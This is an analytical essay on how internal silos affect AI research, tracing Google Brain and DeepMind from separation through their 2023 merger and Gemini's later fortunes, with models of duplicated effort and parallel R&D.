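# What Internal Silos Cost AI Research: Google Brain, DeepMind and Need-to-Know

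## How research moves through an AI lab, and what a silo is

A silo is a group within an organisation whose work and results do not readily reach the other groups, whatever the reason. AI companies have several kinds of silo. Some are accidents of history. Google, for example, ran two large research labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, which worked separately until the company merged them in 2023. Others are deliberate, because a company fears that what one team has learned will leak to a competitor. Both kinds harm research, and how much depends on how these companies turn research into a finished model.

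### From a small experiment to a large run

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, a training program has the model predict the next piece of an enormous body of text and corrects it after each guess. Engineers call the processing power for this work "compute" and usually think of it as a number of chips running for a number of hours. A training run is one complete attempt to train a model.

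The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its data and code along with its models, trained one mid-sized model in about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at $2.75 million. Frontier labs, the companies or divisions that train the most capable general models, spend much more. Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

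Jeff Dean, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2025 that better methods contribute at least as much as more and better chips to the progress from one model to the next. He and his colleague Noam Shazeer described how a method gets into a model. A researcher first tries an idea on a model perhaps a thousandth of the full size, where a test takes an hour or two. Most ideas fail. Shazeer, half joking, gave a brilliant idea that is "just certain to work" a 2% chance. Ideas that succeed move on to medium-sized models and then to larger ones.

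The team then combines the promising changes and checks whether they still help together, a step Shazeer called integrating. Dean gave the example of a new way of feeding in video, which might interact badly with a new way of updating the parameters. When Patel asked how often changes fail to work together, Shazeer said half the time. That is an off-the-cuff figure about one company, but even a much lower one would make integration a large part of the job.

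Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, describes much the same process there in *Reflections on OpenAI*. Ideas start as small experiments, and the promising ones go into a bigger run.

The final training run takes the smaller share of an AI lab's research compute budget. Denain and Wu (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of what the company spent on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. These estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but if the pattern is general, two groups that unknowingly run the same experiments are wasting money from the larger part of the budget.

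### A small example

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, maintains *nanochat* (2025), a small public program for training a chat model. In early March 2026, the program took 2.02 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips to train a model that matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. At roughly $24 an hour for the machine, that cost about $48. Karpathy then set an AI agent to look for improvements. Over two days, it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). The agent found them on a 12-layer model, and they also worked on one with 24 layers. Together they cut the training time to 1.80 hours (Schmid, *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*).

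Each attempt is a training run, and its compute is eight chips running for about two hours. Dividing 2.02 by 1.80 gives a compute multiplier of about 1.12, which means the new recipe gets from the same machine what the old recipe would have got from a machine 12% larger. In *Compute Multipliers* (jbetker, 2023), the researcher James Betker explains the term the same way. For the company that makes it, he writes, a discovery that raises efficiency by 20% is like waking up with 20% more chips. Betker reserves the term for discoveries that help at every model size. According to Amodei, multipliers of about 1.2 are common at frontier labs, while a multiplier of 10 is rare.

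The twenty changes came to 12% together, or about 0.6% each on average, so nobody would miss any one of them. The gain came from having all twenty in the same recipe. Putting them there is the job of an integrator, a person or small team that combines the results of several groups into one training run. This was easy for Karpathy's agent because it made every change itself, along a single path, in 630 lines of code. In a large lab, the twenty changes might come from a dozen teams.

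### Why the integrator's job is hard

The same 12% on the Allen Institute's run would have saved about $300,000 if the gain had held at that size, but such gains often do not. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten optimizers (rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training) against the standard one, AdamW. The optimizers' inventors had typically claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, but some of the twofold speedups in the literature came entirely from a badly tuned baseline. With AdamW properly tuned, the best new method was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

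Small tests can also make a technique look worse than it would be in a larger model. In experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), some techniques did harm in small models and matched the baseline only as the models grew, so a team that tested them only at small sizes would have thrown them out. Lourie, Cho and colleagues, in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), think careless tuning explains much of why small tests mislead. They could not see the regular relation between model size and performance when they tried 4 settings at each size, but it was clear and accurate when they tried 256.

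Small experiments are still useful, though they can mislead. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 collections of training text and found that ranking them with small models of a single size correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for a larger model about 80% of the time. That is a good rate for a test that takes little compute.

An integrator therefore needs to know more than whether something worked. They also need to know how large the test model was, how hard the team tuned the old method before declaring the new one better, and which variants failed. The Allen Institute has publicly documented one way of handling this. Ettinger and colleagues describe a late stage of training in which researchers tested individual data sources separately in quick, lightweight trials, then ran central integration tests on candidate mixtures of them.

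Adding people does not obviously help. Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo researchers, argues in *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that a lab can easily add staff to gather data or build tests, but that enlarging the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data "seems impossible". French-Owen writes that the best research managers at OpenAI connect many separate efforts and bring them together in a bigger training run, and that there are very few such managers.

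### What counts as a silo

An integrator depends on records as much as on discoveries, so the "work and results" in the definition of a silo have to include code, settings and failed attempts. A group that shares only a polished summary twice a year is still, for most purposes, a silo.

Groups can do different work without being silos. One team collects data, another writes software for the chips, and a third works on the model's manner of speaking. This specialisation does not harm the flow of ideas as long as people can look at each other's work and in practice do. Lambert similarly advises in Interconnects that teams should avoid information silos, but that there can be organisational distance between those whose work does not interact.

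A compartment is a silo that a company creates on purpose, for secrecy, with a list of the people allowed to know what is inside. The list follows the need-to-know rule, under which the company tells each person only what their own task requires. Someone has to judge what that is, which is difficult because a researcher often cannot tell beforehand which of another team's results will matter. The integrator's task requires knowing nearly everything.

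Secrecy towards outsiders is different from internal secrecy, and a lab that tells the public nothing can still share a great deal with its own staff. French-Owen calls OpenAI "a very secretive place" and could not tell people in any detail what he was working on. Yet when his team needed help to launch Codex, a coding product, it asked the managers of ChatGPT, and two experienced engineers joined the next day. OpenAI still restricted some access internally, since it ran several workspaces with different permissions on Slack, its internal chat system. Labs tend to have a similar mix of openness and restriction.

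Two labs under one owner that publish papers but do not share code are harder to classify. They are still two silos, even though each can read the other's papers, because each learns roughly what any competitor could learn about the other. Papers come out late and seldom cover failures in detail, and a lab that wants to use the other's result has to rebuild it from the description. The silos are compartments only if somebody set them up to keep secrets.

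A team behind a locked door is a compartment if management keeps a list of who may enter and forbids those inside to discuss the work, but not if the team only wants quiet and posts its results where colleagues will see them. Lambert's view that training teams need "extreme isolation" from a company's other goals is therefore compatible with his warning about silos. A compartment can also block information in only one direction. If the people inside can read everything outside, they need never repeat their colleagues' work, but their colleagues may well repeat theirs.

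The hardest case is a single open codebase in which no team reads the others' work. These teams are silos by the definition, which depends on whether work reaches people, not on whether they have permission to look. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and French-Owen still came across about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues. This duplication doesn't prove that the teams were siloed. He attributes it to a habit of letting whichever team does the work make the decisions, so some teams may have known about an existing library and preferred their own.

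Even people who read shared code miss things. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. For months, one of the program's settings had no effect, and no warning appeared. The contestants had good reason to study the code closely, but they missed the fault, which an AI agent eventually found.

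Silos can harm a lab in three ways. The first is duplicated effort, where one group repeats work it would have skipped had it known about another group's. The second is slower diffusion, where an idea takes longer to spread from the group that found it to the groups that could use it. The third is rivalry, where groups compete for chips, staff or credit and begin to guard their work from each other.

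### What evidence there is

First-hand accounts are the most direct evidence, because people such as Dean and French-Owen saw the work from inside. But Dean still has a position at Google to protect, and French-Owen calls his own view a "little window" into a big company. Press reports can quote people on both sides of an internal divide, including some who will only speak anonymously, so readers can rarely check who is speaking or what grudges they may hold.

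Because the speedrun's papers and code are public, METR could trace 77 successive records by 36 contributors, who cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, and could classify where each idea came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times faster, while ideas that originated in the contest made it 1.6 times faster. But the record includes only successful attempts, and the model has 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. The speedrun is also open by design, so it has no closed groups to compare with open ones. Studies of other organisations can make that comparison, and some have far better data than anyone has on AI labs. Their weakness is that a drug company or a weapons programme does not have to combine everyone's findings in one enormous training run.

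Measurements from the frontier labs themselves are missing, partly for commercial reasons. Betker explains what a compute multiplier is but declines to say where to find one, noting that Amodei counts Anthropic's among the company's most valuable secrets. A lab that published how its improvements combine, or which teams had found the same one, would reveal some of the improvements. The way labs organise their training teams is also "a closely guarded secret", according to Lambert, whose essay draws on off-the-record conversations. Denain and Wu had spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies had to disclose them when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

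There may also be less to publish than one might expect. To count the experiments that two groups both ran, someone has to read both groups' records, and the more strictly the groups are separated, the fewer people can do that.

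## Google Brain and DeepMind, from separation to merger and after

The dates, job titles and models in the history of Google's two labs are documented. Explanations of why the labs stayed apart, and how much it hurt them, rest mostly on the recollections of people, several of whom are anonymous.

### Two labs under one owner

Google Brain began in 2011 and grew within Google Research, in California. Jeff Dean, one of its founders, had written an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting their parameters) on many processors at once, but the 32 processors he had were far too few. He returned to the idea at Google in late 2011 because computers had become fast enough for neural networks to handle real problems such as speech and vision, he recalled in *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a Latent Space podcast interview from February 2026.

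DeepMind was a year older and based in London. Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy and game designer who later studied neuroscience, founded it with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human mental work. Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis told The Verge, in an interview that TechYes republished, that DeepMind joined because it "could see that a lot more compute was going to be needed". Facebook had offered more money. *Book review*, a LessWrong forum post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, says Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

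DeepMind wanted Google's machines but wanted to keep its distance in most other respects. Millicosm's *Book Review* recounts from the same biography that Hassabis bargained for an oversight committee as well as a price, because he did not fully trust a large corporation with the technology. When the two labs merged, Gizmodo's *Call Me 'DeepBrain'* noted that DeepMind and Brain staff had worked thousands of miles apart and in different specialities. They also answered to different bosses. When Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, DeepMind became a separate Alphabet business while Brain stayed in Google Research.

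DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking more independence from Google. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they believed no single company should control powerful AI. Hassabis told staff on a video call that April that the effort was over, and that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces the passage, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Nobody has published evidence that the talks changed what DeepMind shared, though a lab negotiating its independence has an obvious reason to keep its code and plans to itself.

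The labs also differed in their aims. According to a 2025 WIRED article quoted at length in 94040's *Google*, a newsletter post by a former Google employee, DeepMind worked on long-term problems in science and mathematics, while Brain had produced more practical things, such as the software that completes sentences in Gmail. A former high-ranking engineer told WIRED that Dean "let people do their thing", whereas DeepMind "felt like an army". Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay by a researcher whom Google had laid off from Brain that January, draws the same contrast between a bottom-up lab and a top-down one. The essayist's team at Brain had worked on machine learning for smell.

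Another former DeepMind researcher remembered a place much less like an army. In an early 2023 interview, which 94040 also quotes, the researcher described small, speculative projects of two or three people and said that 50-person projects were unheard of before language models. The two former employees may both be right about different projects, but either anonymous account alone would give a misleading picture of DeepMind.

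Some ideas and people did move between the labs. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. DeepMind used it in AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which later won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel Prize. The design was public, so labs outside Google could use it too, and OpenAI built GPT on it. Oriol Vinyals, who worked with Dean on distillation, a way of training a small model on the outputs of a large one, later moved to DeepMind.

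### Dean's one-page memo

By 2022 several groups at Google were training large language models, and each wanted more chips. The hosts of Latent Space asked Dean about a criticism from a former colleague who had also worked at OpenAI. The colleague thought OpenAI had been willing to bet everything on one thing, while Google gave everyone a quota of compute. Dean said he would "somewhat agree", and that he had once written a one-page memo "saying we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources".

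He then listed the separate efforts. Google Research, and Brain in particular, had projects on large language models. Other parts of Brain and Google Research had projects on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. DeepMind had Chinchilla, a language model, and Flamingo, which took in pictures along with text. The compute and Google's best people were split among these projects. Dean proposed one effort to train a single model that would be multimodal from the start and good at everything. He said that this "was the origin of the Gemini effort". He also chose the name, which is Latin for twins, because two organisations were coming together. He liked the echo of NASA's Gemini programme too, because it had led to Apollo.

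Google has not published the memo, and Dean gave no date for it. He told the story while he was still Google's chief scientist and Gemini was doing well, and in the story he turns out to have been right. But others agree with him on the central point. Hassabis, who ran the other lab, said the same month that "even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, Fortune).

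An earlier account is in some ways better evidence than either, because it was published before anyone could know how things would turn out. In March 2023, The Information reported that Brain and DeepMind had each wanted to build a competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4. Both projects would have needed enormous computing power, so the labs had "little choice but to work together", according to an unnamed person cited in The Decoder's summary of the story.

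All three accounts are about dividing a budget, which is different from duplicating effort. If Google had split its compute evenly between two projects, each would have had half as much as a pooled project. Amodei put a common improvement in method at a compute multiplier of about 1.2, and four of those multiply to about 2.07. Each smaller project would therefore have needed about four more such improvements than the pooled one to match it.

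Openness would have recovered some of that, because each lab could have used the other's discoveries. But it would not have added any chips, and two teams that share every result still have to divide the hardware if both want to train a frontier model. Dean's memo is thus strong evidence that Google did not have enough chips for competing projects, but only indirect evidence about silos. A link between the two is plausible, since groups that do not share code, staff or plans are likely to each want their own model.

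The list also shows that language and multimodal work were separate even within Brain and Google Research, where everyone was under the same management. Merging Brain with DeepMind could therefore at best remove some of the fragmentation.

### The merger and what followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's management declared an internal "code red". Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. That same month, according to The Decoder, people from both labs were already working on Gemini, and Dean, Google's most senior AI executive, was writing code for it. On 20 April 2023, Google announced that Brain and DeepMind would become one unit, Google DeepMind. The joint project therefore began before the merger, which gave it a management structure.

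*Google DeepMind*, the announcement by Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, gave two reasons for the merger. Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote that combining the talent in one focused team, backed by Google's computing resources, would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The new unit would also help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Neither man mentioned repeated experiments or ideas that had failed to reach the other lab. An announcement to staff is an unlikely place to admit such problems, so the omission proves little.

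Hassabis became chief executive of the merged lab. Dean became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, reporting to Pichai, and his first project was a series of multimodal models. Pichai called this an elevated role. Two people familiar with the change said, in a story that Fortune (2023) carried, that Dean was also moving out of management. The rest of Google Research, which worked on subjects such as algorithms, privacy, health and quantum computing, stayed outside the merger.

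Google announced the first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months later. WIRED reported that some employees had to coordinate across eight time zones. Dean, Noam Shazeer and a third colleague led Gemini's development and had to choose among requests from teams across the company for fluent Japanese translation, better coding or sharper video analysis.

In April 2024 Pichai consolidated again, moving the teams in Google Research that still built AI models into Google DeepMind to concentrate the compute-intensive work in one place. The need for this move suggests that the first merger had left some of Dean's fragments separate. Neowin reported that Google kept moving groups into the lab after that. In June 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, the new title of chief AI architect and put him in charge of future AI products across the company,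 according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

### A rise, a slump and a recovery

By late 2025 the merger looked like a success. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, topped two rankings the industry follows closely: LMArena, where people vote between competing models' answers, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own. Alphabet's shares had risen about 65% by the end of the year.

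Big Technology, a newsletter, gave part of the credit to the pooling of the two labs and their compute. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Mallaby said Hassabis had brought "strike teams", a method from the video-game business, to the merged lab and had moved researchers onto shared codebases to work towards defined goals. Most other accounts of the merger cover only talent and chips, but a shared codebase also changes what researchers can see of each other's work.

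By August 2026 Google's next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and OpenAI and Anthropic had moved well ahead, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Shazeer had announced in June that he was leaving for OpenAI, and Jumper had gone to Anthropic. On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis would step down as the lab's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. News also came that day that Dean was leaving to start a company, along with Vinyals and two of Google's most senior engineers, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le.

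Two days later, SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI to investors, published *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*. In it, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) declared that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and that its odds of ever having the best model again had "dropped to zero". They ranked Gemini eighth or ninth among competing model families, depending on how one counts, and wrote that Google had quietly cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro. They based their case partly on published benchmarks and partly on what they called industry chatter.

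The prediction was soon out of date. On 30 September, Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, after what Mills described in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) as a long gap at the top of its range. General access followed on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Two weeks later, Google released a stronger model, Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu described in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) as the company's best, with particular strength in cybersecurity and long tasks. Google released a cheaper model, Neon, in November. By December 2026, Gemini 4 ranked with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as one of the three strongest available to the public.

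Most of the work behind this recovery must have happened in the lab that Hassabis ran, rather than under the new management, with contributions from some of the people who had just left. Argon appeared eight weeks after the leadership change, and Google was already promoting Gemini 4 when Kan and colleagues wrote in early August.

Whether Google was winning also depended on the measure. In May 2026, as Google's models were slipping down the rankings, the New York Times published a story about the company's success with customers, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google said that the number of regular Gemini users had more than doubled in a year, to 900 million. This figure is a poor guide to how well research was flowing inside the lab, because a company that can put a chatbot in front of everyone who uses its search engine will gain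 users even with the second- or third-best model.

### Other reasons Google recovered after 2023

The most obvious alternative explanation is that ChatGPT frightened Google into acting. Google presented LaMDA, a chatbot built on its own language model, in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's founding product manager, later said on the Big Technology podcast that Google had held it back because its answers fell far short of the standard for Google Search, executives feared embarrassing or dangerous replies, and they doubted that people wanted a chatbot that made things up. Those reasons can explain the decision without the separation between Brain and DeepMind. Google reversed it within months of ChatGPT's release, and Bard was out before the labs had merged. "Purpose was back," the former high-ranking engineer told WIRED about the period after the merger, but the emergency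 could have restored that sense of purpose without the reorganisation.

Compute is another possible explanation for both the rise and the slump. Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, so it avoided the shortages that hit companies dependent on Nvidia. The merged lab could devote that supply to one model. In 2026, Google began selling a good deal of it. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of all TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, on top of the TPUs Anthropic already rents. Google's researchers were frustrated to see compute go to competitors while their own projects waited, according to a CNBC report cited in Tech Brew's *Google's AI godfathers are logging off*.

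The sales complicate Dean's argument. He wanted to stop Google's research groups from splitting the company's chips among themselves, but after the merger the main competition for chips was between the lab and Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power. Merging research groups could not resolve that competition.

A third explanation is the change from writing papers to building products. The former DeepMind researcher quoted by 94040 said promotions had depended on being the first or last author of a paper, which limits the credit to two people per paper. Researchers argued at length over those places and avoided projects where they would not get one. The researcher said OpenAI had dropped the separate title of research scientist and hired strong engineers who were content to be one of many people behind GPT-4. The Modern Descartes essay describes a similar incentive at Google,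 where researchers' promotions depended for some time on recognition from outside the company.

The incentive to be first author is a serious alternative to the silo explanation because it would have held Google back even if the two labs had shared everything. Researchers who each want to be first author will not build a model that needs hundreds of people. The incentive also creates small silos, since two researchers racing to publish have little reason to show half-finished work to other teams.

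The labs also differed in their beliefs about scale. According to *Book review*, DeepMind underrated the gains from simply making models larger around 2019 and fell behind as a result. Dean had been arguing for larger networks since Brain began, but the idea does not seem to have prevailed even there, since Brain under Dean also spread its compute over many projects. Poor communication between California and London may therefore not explain DeepMind's mistake.

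Google also brought back Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, who had left in 2021 to found Character.AI. He returned in 2024 through a deal with that company and became one of Gemini's leaders. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, returned to the office in 2023 and, by Hassabis's account, was programming alongside the Gemini team.

Explanations for the 2026 slump are just as varied. Millicosm argues that Hassabis spread the lab over too many side projects, such as weather prediction and automated theorem-proving, while competitors concentrated on language models. Kan and colleagues blame slow bureaucracy and a lack of conviction about AI, which they see in the decision to sell the chips. 94040, whose author discloses owning Google shares, argues that academic researchers were poorly suited to the long, tedious work of improving a product, and that losing them would help Gemini.

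Three years after the merger, none of these three critics mentions a barrier between the old Brain and the old DeepMind, though all were looking hard for something to blame. That counts slightly in the merger's favour, but they were all outsiders and might not have known of one.

### What the merger cost

The Modern Descartes essayist, writing within a week of the announcement, expected both labs to end up worse off. Google would cancel projects, merge others and move staff around, and people would leave. DeepMind's top-down habits would clash with Brain's bottom-up ones, and the turbulence would bring any gain in efficiency "down to, or even below zero". The essayist had just lost a job at Brain and admitted to jumbled thoughts, but made a clear prediction, which most commentators did not.

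The essay was largely right about the disruption. The reorganisation "had some bumps", as Fortune put it, including a botched release of an image generator. According to the same article, the AI unit now worked almost entirely on general-purpose models, whereas DeepMind had once spent years on subjects such as protein folding. The essay looks too gloomy about the net result. If infighting had cancelled all the gains from merging, the lab would have needed some other large enough improvement to produce Gemini 3 Pro.

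The departures from the AlphaFold team show how the narrower focus could drive people out. Google moved Jumper and a colleague, Jonas Adler, from the kind of research at which they were outstanding to a group called Code Strike, which was meant to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in programming. Jumper soon announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and another member of the AlphaFold team, Alexander Pritzel, were to join him, according to a Financial Times report quoted in 94040.

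The merger does not explain every departure. Axios reported that several employees said publicly they had resigned over Google's April 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use its technology. Sifted had reported as early as 2023 that the best AI researchers had more choices than ever, and investors were offering billions to well-known researchers who wanted to start companies. Two separate labs would have faced the same offers. The merger also left Google with no second frontier team to fall back on when Gemini 3.5 Pro ran late, because all its effort was behind Gemini.

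### What one company's history can show

Comparing Google before and after the April 2023 merger can't isolate the merger's effect. Google had Bard before it, and two and a half years later had arguably the best model in the world. But the merger pooled the compute, moved researchers onto shared code, and put one man in charge of both labs, all at once. ChatGPT had already changed what management wanted, and the chip supply, the promotion rules and Gemini's leadership were changing in the same period. Google might have done as well if it had kept the labs separate and given all its frontier compute to one of them, but there is no way to test this.

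Comparing Google's results before and after the merger would be misleading even if nothing else had changed, because Google merged its labs when it was far behind. Companies reorganise at low points, and their results then tend to improve whatever management does, because part of the trouble was temporary bad luck or a bad bet. A before-and-after comparison credits all of that improvement to the reorganisation.

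Google's place in the rankings has also swung widely since the merger. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025, Gemini was eighth or ninth in August 2026, and Gemini 4 returned to the front that autumn, all under the same merged lab. These swings are about as large as the one people attribute to the merger, so whatever caused them could have caused the earlier one too. Rankings also depend on competitors, so a lab that improves steadily can still fall from first place to ninth if eight others improve faster.

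The merged lab reached the top of the field twice, so combining two proud labs with different cultures need not ruin them, as some at Brain had feared it would. Ending the separation does not guarantee a lead, however. The leaders of both labs, who might have been expected to defend their own organizations, say that Google did not have the resources for two frontier projects. None of this shows how many chips or months Google lost to the separation.

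Google has the records for a much better test. Its engineers could take a few hundred improvements found at Brain or DeepMind between 2020 and 2025 and find when each one first appeared in another team's code. They could then compare how quickly improvements spread within each original lab and between the two labs. Alarm over ChatGPT and the larger supply of chips should have sped up both kinds of spread. If spread between the labs sped up much more after the merger in April 2023, the difference would be a fair estimate of the merger's effect on the spread of ideas.

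## Duplicated effort, and when repetition is useful

Two labs that work on the same subject for years without reading each other's code will duplicate some work. It is hard to say how much of this is waste, because a sensible lab also repeats a good deal of work on purpose.

Repeated work is duplicated effort only if the second group would have skipped it had it known about the first group's work. A rumour that another team exists isn't enough, because the second group needs the work in a form it can use. Two similar programs in a company's files are repeated work, but whether they are duplicated effort depends on why the second team wrote its own.

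Replication is repeating work to check it. Wen and colleagues, for example, retested optimizers whose published speedups they doubted and found that the gains mostly vanished in larger models. A lab that had trusted the published speedups would have planned its next large run around them.

Replication also trains people. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that he learned a lot in 2018 by rebuilding published image models until his training curves matched the originals. He said this taught him techniques that people don't really talk about.

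Accidental repetition could also serve as a check, since two groups that reach the same result independently have better evidence than one. But someone has to compare the results, and in a siloed lab nobody does, so the lab funds a replication without getting the benefit.

Parallel search means deliberately trying several approaches to the same goal when nobody knows which will work. In 1942 the American atomic bomb programme backed five ways of making fissionable material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and took four into production. The economist F. M. Scherer gives this example in his review *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011).

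### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In 1961 he published the classic argument for parallel search, concluding that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". In his example, which Scherer retells, an air force wants a new fighter and has several designs on paper.

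Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The test shows whether the design is good or poor. There is a 40% chance that it is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. If it is poor, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is therefore 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million.

With two prototypes, the air force pays $20 million for the tests, but the chance that both designs are poor is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Even with the second prototype included, the expected cost falls to $88 million, and the expected time falls from 58 months to about 51. Further prototypes save more time but cost more money, so the best number depends on how much delay costs. The last column below uses Nelson's charge of $1 million for each month.

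| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

Three prototypes are best because the third costs $10 million and reduces the other costs by $11.5 million, while a fourth would reduce them by only $6.9 million.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the obvious alternative of trying the designs one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes almost 66 months. Working in sequence is therefore the better choice for someone with little money and no hurry, and Scherer notes that small university projects typically do so. A frontier lab racing its competitors has plenty of money and is in a hurry.

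*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier RAND study (Nelson, 1959), argues that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, when it is very uncertain which approach is best, and when a prototype is cheap compared with the whole system. AI research often meets all three conditions. Most ideas fail, and a test on a tiny model costs almost nothing compared with the final training run.

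But the savings in Nelson's example require that the prototypes have different designs and that someone sees all the test results before the expensive stage begins. Silos tend to prevent both. If two groups, unaware of each other, each carry a prototype through to a finished aircraft, the expected cost is $180 million instead of $88 million, and the first usable aircraft arrives no sooner. If both groups also pick the same design, even the gain in time disappears.

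Scherer adds that the case for parallel projects is stronger when the teams can learn from each other as they work. Nelson's argument therefore supports funding several teams but gives little reason to isolate them. Whether isolated teams think of more varied designs is a separate question.

When companies compete, nobody decides how many attempts there should be at the same problem. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* models competing firms and finds that competition can produce too much duplication, although uncertainty justifies some. A single company has an advantage because whoever controls its research budget can choose the number of attempts, provided they know what the teams are doing.

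### Four groups and twelve improvements

Suppose there are twelve undiscovered improvements to a training recipe, and four groups each find three. If the groups share their work and avoid repeating each other's, they find all twelve.

Now suppose they can't see each other's work and each finds three of the twelve at random. Any one group misses a given improvement with probability 9/12, or 0.75, and all four miss it with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The expected number of different improvements found is therefore 12 × (1 − 0.75⁴), or about 8.2. On average, nearly a third of the groups' twelve discoveries are repeats.

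The share of repeats rises quickly with the number of groups:

| Groups | Discoveries in total | Different improvements | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 5.3 | 13% |
| 3 | 9 | 6.9 | 23% |
| 4 | 12 | 8.2 | 32% |
| 8 | 24 | 10.8 | 55% |
| 12 | 36 | 11.6 | 68% |

The second group adds 2.25 new improvements on average, the fourth about 1.3 and the eighth 0.4. If more than four groups keep searching the same pool, some repetition is unavoidable. A lab that could see the overlap would move the extra groups to another problem.

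The size of the pool matters at least as much. If there were 120 improvements to find instead of twelve, the same four groups would repeat less than 4% of their discoveries. Real groups also don't search at random. Data specialists and chip specialists will rarely find the same thing, while four groups that all start with the most obvious ideas will overlap much more than the table shows.

Research groups in the same field may draw on a common pool of ideas. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many scientific problems, and many possible approaches to them, are public knowledge, so the solutions are "in the air". This is less true of applied work, where firms keep more to themselves. Researchers at Brain and DeepMind read the same papers and would have had many of the same ideas about what to try next.

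Most of the duplicated effort goes into ideas that fail. Andrej Karpathy's agent needed 700 experiments to find 20 useful changes, or 35 for each. At that rate, twelve discoveries take about 420 experiments. If each of the four groups tries a random quarter of 420 possible ideas, without knowing what the others have tried, about 133 of their 420 experiments are repeats, and nearly all of those are failures. Failures are also the results that groups are least likely to write up for anyone else.

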